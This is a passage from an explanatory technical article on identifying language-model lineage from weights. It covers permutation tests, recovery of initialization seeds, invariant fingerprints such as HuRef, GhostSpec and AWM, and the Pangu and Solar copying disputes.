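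Reordering the units of one layer doesn't affect the others, so each layer gives a separate p-value. Fisher's method combines these by adding their logarithms and comparing the total with the distribution expected for independent models. Weak evidence from many layers adds up quickly. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about one in 60 million.

### When the assumptions fail

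The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The developer must have drawn the starting weights so that every order of the hidden units was equally likely, as ordinary initialization does. The training procedure must also treat units the same regardless of position, as common optimizers do.

A procedure that gave each unit a learning rate based on its number would break the second assumption. Strictly speaking, dropout breaks it too. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and once the list of switched-off positions is fixed, units 5 and 6 can be treated differently. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues prove a more general version of their theorem that covers dropout, and they note that developers of language models have mostly stopped using dropout.

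Only one of the two models has to meet these assumptions. A company that knows how it trained its own model can therefore test another developer's model without trusting that developer's account of its training, and the risk of a false match stays at the stated level.

The basic test can miss a real match. If the child's uploader rearranges its four units into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, along with their outgoing weights, the model behaves as before, and step 2 still finds every true partner with a cosine of 0.96. But the partners are now in positions 2, 4, 1, 3, so r is 0 and the p-value is 13/24, or 0.54. With almost no effort, the uploader has made the child indistinguishable from an unrelated model on this test. Like a low cosine, a large p-value is therefore only weak evidence of independence. The basic test also requires the two models to have matrices of the same shape. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues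 built a second test that avoids both problems by aligning the units first, but it lacks the basic test's mathematical guarantee.

### Results on released models

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues collected 21 public models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B and documented origins, which makes 210 pairs. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. All 69 related pairs had p-values at or below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. Some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B:

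| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Difference in outputs (log scale) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (first generation) | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The third column measures how much the models' next-word predictions differ, with more negative numbers meaning more similar predictions. By this measure, first-generation LLaMA is closer to Llama 2 than any of Llama 2's descendants in the table are. But Meta trained the two generations separately, which is clear from their weights.

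The perfect score is somewhat narrow evidence, because 66 of the 69 related pairs come from the Llama 2 family, which makes up 12 of the 21 models. But that family includes some heavily retrained models. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a fine-tune of CodeLlama, which was itself trained from Llama 2. Those two rounds of training added 750 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 37.5% of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2, and the order of the hidden units still survived.

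The slower test with 99 shuffled copies also gave all related pairs the lowest p-value it can produce, 0.01, using only the distance between the weights. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this distance is unreliable, because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the shuffled copies solve this problem by giving each pair its own baseline. A p-value of 0.01 is still not enough for a large search, since one or two of 141 unrelated pairs should reach it by chance.

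The test also worked in a smaller trial on models with 70 billion weights. Comparing Llama 2 70B with Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from Mistral in early 2024, again gave a p-value as small as the arithmetic could represent. Comparing Llama 2 70B with Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same shape and comes from the same company, gave a p-value of 0.571. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that Miqu derives from Llama 2. The test shows only that the two are not independent, but the direction of descent is clear because Llama 2 came out months earlier.

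To check that shared training data would not be mistaken for a shared initialization, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues trained two models from scratch with the OLMo architecture and the same dataset. Only the starting weights and the order of the data differed. After 18 billion tokens, the p-value from the weights was 0.819, and it was at least 0.64 at all three earlier checkpoints. Because 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training, the experiment alone does not rule out such a mistake for fully trained models. Most of the support for ruling it out comes from the theorem, which holds for any training data.

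The same calculation, applied to single matrices, can show that two models share only some of their parts. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid whose developers took some layers from Mistral-7B. In the first layer, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues found a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for one attention matrix, but 0.52 and 0.72 for two of the three matrices in the small network that follows. The embedding tables also matched, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. These p-values lack the full guarantee. For example, each row of an embedding table belongs to a particular word, so the rows are not interchangeable as hidden units are.

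### Biases that date from before training

The permutation test shows that two models had a common starting point, but not what that starting point was. Other researchers have looked for traces of the initialization itself.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that even an untrained language model predicts some tokens much more often than others. They initialized a small model in the style of Llama 2 and fed it 10,000 sequences of random tokens. For 80% of the inputs, the model's top prediction came from the same 20% or so of the vocabulary. These tokens depended on the random seed, the number from which software generates all the model's starting weights. Another seed gave a bias of about the same size towards different tokens.

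Training overwrites most of this. Tong and colleagues took the tokens that were most biased at the start and compared how their probabilities rose and fell across the 10,000 inputs before and after training. The average rank correlation settled at only about 0.006 but did not decay to zero. A correlation that small can't be detected from a single token, because with 10,000 inputs chance alone produces values of about 0.007 in either direction. Averaging over 100 unrelated tokens would shrink the noise to about 0.0007, and 0.006 would then stand out clearly.

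One detection method feeds both models random vectors instead of real words, so that the inputs can't match a passage in either model's training data. It picks out the output positions with the lowest average scores in each model. These positions can be tokens or, for a stronger signal, entries in the model's last internal layer. For every position picked out in both models, the method calculates the rank correlation between the two models across the inputs. It then compares the whole set of correlations with a set calculated from pure noise, and counts the models as related if the p-value is below 0.01. The method needs the weights to run the models, but it compares what the models compute rather than the weights themselves.

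Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on the same 10 billion or so tokens of web text, in the same order. Comparing each trained model with its own untrained starting point gave p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.003 in the last internal layer. Comparing it with the starting point from a different seed gave 0.035 or more. Because each comparison included an untrained model, these results don't show whether two trained models could look related merely because they had learned the same language. Tong and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models from two seeds on the same web text, then training one of them further on computer code or children's stories. The p-values between the two models were 0.48 or higher.

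The conference version of *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the biases as weak but detectable throughout training, and earlier techniques as vulnerable when the training data changes. The second claim needs qualifying, because the plain cosine between weights still separated a related model from an unrelated one after both were trained on the same code. The related model scored 0.585 with its true parent, and the unrelated model scored 0.301. Tong and colleagues count the 0.585 as a failure, but that result comes from their fixed threshold of 0.8.

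For released models, the permutation test gives much stronger evidence. These are the SeedPrints results for some descendants of Llama 2 7B:

| Descendant | Tokens of further training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 370 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| WizardMath 7B | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| CodeLlama 7B | 500 billion | 0.002 |

A p-value of 0.002 is reasonable evidence of a shared initialization if the investigator already suspects CodeLlama. But in a search through three million models, about 6,000 unrelated ones would have p-values that low by chance. In the test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, CodeLlama's p-value was too small for the computer to represent, so this problem did not arise.

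SeedPrints also did no better than simpler comparisons of weights in a benchmark of 58 models, which included fine-tuned, quantized, merged and distilled copies. It scored 0.992 overall, while two of the older methods scored 0.995 and 0.994. A score of 1 would mean that every related pair ranked above every unrelated one. All three methods scored perfectly on distilled models, presumably because the students started from weights in the teacher's family. A student that started from fresh random weights would have no initialization in common with its teacher.

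### Recovering the seed

In the PyTorch forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, someone replied that the seed can't be worked out from a model's weights unless the developer stored the seed and the script. They added that even a known seed might be of little use, because different hardware might generate different random numbers.

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, recovered the seeds of several leading models from their published weights and presented the results in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The dependence on hardware, which the forum reply treated as an obstacle, proved informative.

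*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that PyTorch produces starting values on a graphics processor with a generator called Philox, which always gives the same numbers for the same seed. The processor splits the work among hundreds of thousands of parallel threads. Each thread has its own list of numbers, such as A1, A2 and so on for thread A, and the threads take turns filling the matrix. Three threads would fill the first six places with A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2, while four would fill them with A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2. The numbers come from the same lists, but their arrangement differs from the fourth place on. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has, so the arrangement of the starting values reveals the type of chip.

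Training overwrites most starting values. Embedding rows for words absent from the training text can stay almost exactly at their starting values, while other weights keep only a faint correlation with theirs. DePue's search generated the starting values for successive combinations of seed and thread layout and compared them with these traces. It then checked the best combination on weights not used in the search.

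*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports a test in which DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on one of the suspected chips, using the seed recovered for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 469 selected rows of starting values, 461 matched the released weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those were identical bit for bit. An older chip could not reproduce these values. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived training, and all 13 matched.

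The search covered roughly 6 trillion combinations, so some high scores would occur by chance. Unemployment Labs expects the best chance match to score about 8 sigma, or eight standard deviations above the average. That seems slightly cautious, since the one-in-6-trillion level for normally distributed scores is about 7.3 sigma. The strongest match for each of the six models at the centre of the report was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test it cites reached 20. Luck is therefore no longer a serious explanation, but the method could still contain a systematic mistake. To check for one, DePue tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the result agreed with the disclosure every time. These checks support the identification of the chips more directly than they support the claims about lineage.

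Unemployment Labs concludes that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group initialized the six models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For five of the models, it considers specially configured AMD chips very unlikely but has not ruled them out. Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, but the conclusion doesn't prove that anyone broke export rules, that the companies also trained the models on those chips, or where the chips were.

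A recovered seed is also evidence about lineage. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro start from the same seed, and Unemployment Labs suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. That is the most likely explanation, but the shared seed doesn't prove it. A developer could also leave the seed unchanged in its training script and train a second model from the same initial weights. Comparing the finished weights should show which happened, because two full training runs would leave the models much further apart than fine-tuning would.

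Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, shows that one part of a model can have a different seed from the rest. Most of its weights come from Moonshot's older models, but a small part matches the newer chips, so Moonshot apparently added a newly initialized component to an existing model. Somebody could similarly take another company's layers and attach a new embedding table. An investigator who recovered the seed from the embedding table alone would then wrongly conclude that the whole model had been initialized independently.

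Developers could probably avoid this kind of search quite easily by choosing a random 64-bit seed. PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion different seeds, and 6 trillion attempts cover less than a millionth of them. The search succeeds when developers choose small or familiar numbers. Someone might still find a way to calculate a random seed instead of guessing it, since *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks on Philox that need few resources. Such attacks might work on rows that training left unchanged bit for bit, but would be much harder to apply to faint correlations.

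## Fingerprints that do not depend on how the weights are written

Reordering a model's hidden units defeats the permutation test without changing the model's outputs. Certain rescalings and rotations of a transformer's weights also leave every output the same. Some researchers therefore compare quantities that these changes cannot affect, and others undo the changes before comparing models.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, worked out how the weights of a standard transformer can be rewritten without changing its outputs. Some rewritings affect the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each word and that every layer reads and adds to. In Llama 2 7B, this list has 4,096 entries. They can be reordered, have their signs flipped, or all be scaled by the same factor, provided that every matrix is adjusted to match. Most other changes to the stream would alter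 the outputs, because the model multiplies each entry by a separate learned factor before every layer. Other rewritings, such as rotations of the attention matrices, affect only a single layer.

### An invariant from the attention matrices

In attention, the model gives each pair of words a score that sets how strongly one word draws on the other. It multiplies the first word's list x by a query matrix W_Q and the second word's list y by a key matrix W_K, then adds up the entry-by-entry products of the results:

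score = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y.

The two matrices affect the score only through their product, W_QᵀW_K. Suppose somebody applies the same rotation R to both. For any rotation, RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so

(RW_Q)ᵀ(RW_K) = W_QᵀRᵀRW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

A rotation by 90 degrees shows how much the separate matrices can change while their product stays the same:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
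|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| W_K | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| W_Q after rotation | 0, −1 | 2, 1 |
| W_K after rotation | −1, −2 | 1, 0 |
| W_QᵀW_K, before and after | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The cosine similarity between each matrix and its rotated version is exactly 0, as if the two were unrelated. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the word's position in the text. This limits which rotations of the matrices preserve the scores, but all of those rotations leave the product unchanged. The value and output matrices determine what information moves from one word to another, and their product is invariant in the same way.

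Reordering the residual stream still rearranges the product. If the stream's two entries swap places, the example product becomes 2, 2 in the first row and 0, 2 in the second. Multiplying by the embedding table E on both sides removes this effect. The result, E W_QᵀW_K Eᵀ, has one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on the order of the stream.

In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced language-model fingerprints based on invariant terms like these. Their method compares products of weight matrices by cosine similarity. It can also turn the invariant terms into an image, which a developer can publish without exposing the weights.

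HuRef relies on the observation that the direction of a model's weights barely changes once pretraining has converged. According to the *HuRef* abstract, this also holds through continued pretraining, but several of the same researchers later found that heavy continued pretraining defeats the method. In the AWM experiments, HuRef recognised only five of ten such models. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from its base model on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, and HuRef's score for that pair was only 0.57 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also devised ways to rewrite a model's weights that evade HuRef without changing the model's outputs.

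### Keeping only the singular values

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, describe a method called GhostSpec that reduces each product to its singular values. Reordering rows and columns doesn't affect these, so both versions of the example product have singular values of about 3.24 and 1.24. GhostSpec needs only the attention weights:

1. In each layer, multiply the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, and calculate the singular values of both products.
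2. Keep the strongest values, using an estimate of how many matter, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate the mean squared difference between every layer of one model and every layer of the other.
4. Find the cheapest way to pair up the layers in order, with a penalty for each one skipped, and convert the average difference into a similarity score.

The last step lets GhostSpec compare models with different numbers of layers. A version that needs less compute compares only how the average singular value changes across the layers.

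The approach assumes that fine-tuning mostly affects the weaker singular values. In a preliminary comparison using the separate attention matrices, the average squared difference was about 0.0002 between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tunes, but 0.0183 between it and unrelated models.

Wang and colleagues then tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs involving Llama 2 7B or Mistral-7B. The related models included fine-tunes, merges, pruned models with up to 70% of their weights removed, models with added layers or components, and copies with rewritten weights. The main version scored 0.987 and the version that needs less computation scored 0.973 on F1, a measure that combines missed relatives and false alarms. Those scores correspond to one and two mistakes. Together with the other methods' F1 scores, they imply that 38 pairs were related and that all three mistakes were missed relatives. The true positive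 rates were therefore about 97% and 95%, with no false positives among the 17 unrelated pairs. These rates are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise its F1 score on the same pairs.

GhostSpec's invariance makes it considerably less able to distinguish between models. A product with millions of entries has at most a few thousand singular values, which contain no information about direction. A matrix with 3.24 and 1.24 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same singular values as the example product, though the two transform inputs differently. Singular values are also never negative and are listed from largest to smallest, so lists from unrelated models tend to look somewhat alike.

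Some of GhostSpec's scores for unrelated models are uncomfortably high. Llama 2 7B scored 0.50 against Meta's older OPT-6.7B, and Llama 2 13B scored 0.78 against Qwen1.5-14B. By comparison, the related Qwen2.5-14B and its programming version scored 0.87. A variant that uses the small networks within the layers gave 0.59 for Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B, although Wang and colleagues describe its scores for unrelated models as near zero.

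The similarity measure can also discard information. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that equals the squared correlation when each fingerprint is a single list of numbers. Two fingerprints with a correlation of −0.9 therefore score 0.81, the same as two with a correlation of +0.9.

### Multiplying through the hidden units

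An invariant can keep far more detail than a list of singular values. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply the outgoing and incoming weight matrices of the small network in each layer. For the earlier toy network with two hidden units, the product is 3 × 2 + (−4) × (−1) = 10. It stays 10 if the units swap, or if the first unit's incoming weight doubles and its outgoing weight halves (1.5 × 4 + 4 = 10).

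In a full model, the product M has a row and a column for every entry of the residual stream. Training tends to give M a sizeable multiple of the identity matrix I, whatever the starting weights, so unrelated models resemble each other in this respect. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract that part:

R = M − (t/d)I,

where t is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. They treat what remains, R, as a long list of numbers and call it a centered residual signature. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching layers. In small GPT-2-type models, subtracting the shared part reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

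Their main language-model test had 45 pairs of these small models, 21 of them related. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, after pruning had removed 70% of the weights, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.004. Quantized copies and merged LoRA fine-tunes scored at least 0.996. Distilled students that started from fresh random weights averaged 0.002, about the same as other independent models.

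Plain cosine similarity also separated all the pairs in this test, so the signature's advantage appears only after the weights are rewritten. Thakur and Khoury reordered the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four public models with seven or eight billion weights. Cosine similarity fell by more than 93% each time, while the signature's score changed by less than one part in ten million.

They also compared Llama 2 7B with three descendants and seven independently trained models:

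| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Yes | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.0004 |
| Six other models | No | Within 0.00005 of zero |

Thakur and Khoury write that all seven unrelated scores were within 0.00005 of zero, but their table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. The difference hardly matters, because CodeLlama scored more than 800 times as high. A bigger limitation is that, with only seven unrelated models for comparison, the smallest p-value the method can give is one in eight, however wide the gap in scores. The small-model test has a similar weakness, since its 45 pairs involve only eight independently trained models.

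The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. It also doesn't cover every rewriting that Zeng, Chen and colleagues identified. Reordering the residual stream rearranges M, so an investigator would have to restore the order first. In an experiment on small networks, optimising a copy to look unrelated lowered its score to the level of an independent model and raised its loss (the measure of error) by only 1.5%.

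### Undoing the rewriting first

AWM (Accurate Weight-Matrix Fingerprint) restores the order of the residual stream before comparing the attention matrices. It needs the two embedding tables and the query and key matrices, but it doesn't need any text or have to run the model.

Each row of an embedding table belongs to a known word, so an investigator can line up the rows of two tables even if somebody has rearranged the columns. Suppose that for three shared words, the parent's two columns are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), and the child's are (0, −3, −1) and (1, 0, 2). The parent's first column has a cosine of 1 with the child's second, and the parent's second has a cosine of −1 with the child's first. The other pairings have cosines of only 0.28 and −0.28. The columns have swapped places, and one has changed sign.

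AWM does this for thousands of columns by solving an assignment problem to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. It then applies the same reordering and sign changes to the query and key matrices. About 100 words shared by the two vocabularies are enough.

Rotations inside attention could still hide a match, so AWM combines alignment with an invariant. For each aligned query matrix, it calculates W_QᵀW_Q, a table of the inner products between all pairs of columns. In the example above, the rows of this table are (4, 2) and (2, 2) before and after the rotation. AWM then compares the two models' tables using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is essentially a cosine similarity after subtracting averages. It does the same for the key matrices and averages the results over all layers.

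Ordinary CKA can give unrelated data a very high score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a score of 0.976 for 200 samples with 8,192 numbers each. This happens because the diagonal of each table holds every item's inner product with itself. Those entries are always positive, and they dominate the comparison when there are few samples and many dimensions. For random data with d dimensions and n samples, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n). Here that is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976, matching the reported value.

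AWM therefore uses a corrected version that leaves out the diagonal and averages about zero for unrelated data. In the AWM experiments, supervised fine-tunes scored about 356 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs with the correction, compared with 18 without it.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones. They compared it with HuRef and with REEF, a method that applies ordinary CKA to the models' activations on 200 texts. The table gives the number of related pairs, out of ten, that each method found with a false positive rate of at most 1%. This limit allows no false positives, since even one among 90 pairs would exceed it.

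| How the base model was changed | REEF | HuRef | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding image, video or sound input | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expansion into several expert networks | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Pruning | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Continued pretraining | 2 | 5 | 10 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, AWM gave no unrelated pair of models a score above 1.5. HuRef's highest score for an unrelated pair was 12, and REEF gave several unrelated pairs scores above 95.

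The margin varied among related pairs. Zeng, Chen and colleagues give most results as standard deviations, but these can be converted back to the 100-point scale using the models for which both figures are available. On that scale, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores about 38, still far above any unrelated pair. A model with one billion weights pruned from Llama 3 8B scores only about 4. The absence of false positives is also limited evidence. The 90 pairs come from just 20 models, so they are not fully independent, and even if they were, a true false-positive rate of about 3% would remain possible.

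### Matching the hidden units twice

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues' second test, which they call *unconstrained*, still works when units have been reordered. It needs both sets of weights and some text to run through the models.

The test uses the two incoming matrices, called gate and up, of the small network in most current language models. Each matrix has one row per hidden unit, and the network multiplies their results unit by unit. Anyone who reorders the rows of one matrix must apparently reorder the other the same way, or the outputs will change.

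The test feeds the same text to both models and records the gate and up values of every hidden unit. It pairs the units of the two models once by their gate values and again by their up values, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of partners. In the earlier example of a child that the permutation test missed, the partners were in positions 2, 4, 1, 3. If the gate and up values both produce that list, the correlation is 1. For unrelated models, the two lists should usually differ.

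This test lacks the mathematical guarantee of the first, so Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues checked how it behaves in practice. On the same 141 independent pairs, the values were again spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.01 should falsely flag about 1% of unrelated pairs. The values for all 69 related pairs again reached the limit of computer arithmetic, so the test detected every one of them at any practical threshold.

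The results are less reassuring for the two OLMo models trained on the same data from different starting weights. Their values fell across four successive checkpoints, from 0.809 to 0.443, 0.343 and then 0.027. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues regard these values as broadly distributed, and a single value of 0.027 is not alarming, but the consistent decline is a reason for caution. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, so these results do not show whether the decline continues in fully trained models.

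The test is also hard to defeat by replacing parts of a model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the small network in each of Vicuna 7B's 32 layers, one layer at a time, with a randomly initialized network twice as wide, which they trained to imitate the original's outputs. The test still found a match with Llama 2 in each replaced layer.

This robustness makes the result harder to interpret. Each replacement started from fresh random weights, so it counts as independent. A match in a single layer can therefore mean that somebody trained that layer to imitate another without copying its weights.

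Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues use the same effect to test older models that lack the gate matrix. For each model, they train a substitute network with gate and up matrices to imitate the original network, then compare the substitutes. Comparing GPT-2 with one of its fine-tunes gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while comparing GPT-2 with the independently trained first GPT model gave 0.359.

### Finding the layers that a model came from

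The unconstrained test compares the units' values on the same text, so the weight matrices don't need to have the same shape, and the test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues call this *localized testing*. They applied it to Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta had said it made by pruning Llama 3.1-8B.

The larger model has 32 layers and the smaller one has 28, giving 896 pairs of layers to compare. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues counted a pair as a match if its value was below 0.0001. If the values behave like p-values, chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches across all the pairs. The matches showed which layers of the larger model Meta had probably used to initialize the smaller one. The same method found matching layers in Llama 3.2-1B, in the Sheared-LLaMA models pruned from Llama 2 7B, and in a pruned version of Llama 3.1 called Minitron.

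The pairings also show which hidden units Meta kept when it reduced the small network in each layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192. In the first layer, the matched units came from all parts of the original network, so Meta apparently didn't just keep the first 8,192.

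## From similar weights to a claim about parentage

Meta had already said that it pruned Llama 3.2-3B from a larger model, so comparing the weights only filled in the details. In most public disputes there is no such statement. Somebody notices that two models have similar weights and accuses a company of copying. An accusation like that contains four separate claims, which need different evidence:

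| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Some measurement gives close values for both models | The measurement |
| Related | The models share an origin for at least some of their weights | A score that independent models practically never reach |
| Descended | The developer of one model started from the other's weights | A clue about which model came first |
| Copied without credit | The developer hid the parent or broke its licence | The developer's statements and the licence |

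Accusers tend to infer copying directly from similarity, as they did with Huawei in 2025 and the South Korean company Upstage in 2026.

### The Pangu dispute

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. A developer can "upcycle" an ordinary model into one of these by copying its small networks to create the experts and then continuing training. HonestAGI thought Huawei had done this.

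Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the accusation on how widely the attention weights spread around their average in each layer. Their method has three steps:

1. For every layer, calculate the standard deviation of all the entries in the query matrix, and do the same for the key, value and output matrices. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so this gives four curves of 48 points each.
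2. Shift and rescale each curve so that only its shape counts.
3. Calculate the correlation between the matching curves of the two models. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curves to the same length first.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

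The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because smooth curves correlate easily. Suppose the spreads in a four-layer model are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those in an unrelated model are 1, 3, 3 and 5. The correlation is 0.95, only because the spread grows with depth in both. If neighbouring layers have similar spreads, as Yoon and colleagues assume when they stretch the curves, 48 layers provide much less evidence than 48 independent observations. An ordinary p-value for the correlation would then be much too small.

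The significance of a high score depends on how high unrelated models score, which is the background distribution. Bin Adil and Aamir describe 0.3 to 0.7 as the range for unrelated pairs, but Yoon and colleagues wrote only that most of their pairs fell in that range. Pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. Those models mostly differ in size, so Alibaba presumably trained many of them separately, and the higher scores may reflect similar data and training methods. If so, independent models can score close to 0.927 without sharing any weights, although this is less likely for models from different companies.

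Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known parents. The curves for Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1-70B were nearly identical to the original's, and the curves stayed very similar when Alibaba upcycled a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts. This is good evidence that the curves survive such changes, but it doesn't help estimate how often unrelated models match. Yoon and colleagues also cite Pangu's 13 trillion tokens of training as proof that the fingerprint survives very long training, which is circular because they have to assume that Pangu came from Qwen.

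*Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of LoRA updates in two small models, LLaMA3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The spreads were almost the same when both models were fine-tuned on the same dataset, and a different dataset produced different spreads. This does not directly contradict the Pangu analysis, because Ye and colleagues measured only the update, by type of matrix, while the Pangu analysis used finished weights layer by layer. A small update hardly affects the finished spread. If a change has 0.44% of the base's norm, like the one in Laya's fine-tune, and is at right angles to the base, the norm grows by only about 0.001%.

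They also found, in a result more relevant to Pangu, that complete models of different sizes had similar spreads within the Qwen and SmolLM2 families. This again suggests that a shared recipe can produce similar spreads without shared weights.

Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its AI lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using open-source code but said it had properly licensed and marked the code. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

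The accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some code but poor evidence about the weights, because anyone can run the same code with newly initialized ones. A former employee separately claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news. This testimony could matter a great deal if documents supported it.

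The 0.927 correlation makes a connection between Pangu and Qwen plausible but doesn't establish it. Both models are public, so anyone could run a stronger test. AWM would be a good choice, since it identified every upcycled or heavily retrained model in its experiments.

### A false alarm over Solar

On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, the head of Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko cited a 96.8% similarity in parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. LayerNorm weights are the short lists of scaling factors in each layer.

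Scaling factors usually start at 1 and stay positive, so almost any two lists of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1) have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting the average of 1 from each list leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which have a cosine of 0. The cosine after subtracting the averages is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places.

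Ko's company published this correction itself. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the disputed pair with a known fine-tune of GLM and with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, an independently developed model. These are the results for the layer where each pair's cosine was highest:

| Pair | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and its fine-tune INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
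| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar's cosine similarity to GLM was no higher than Phi's. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. A fine-tuned model's layer 10 should resemble its parent's layer 10 much more than its parent's layer 30. But the average cosine was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for all other pairs, so position made almost no difference.

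Meanwhile, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, had presented training logs and checkpoints at a briefing for about 70 people on 2 January, Digital Today reported. Early checkpoints are useful evidence in a dispute because they should show the model developing from random weights, and a convincing series would be hard to forge.

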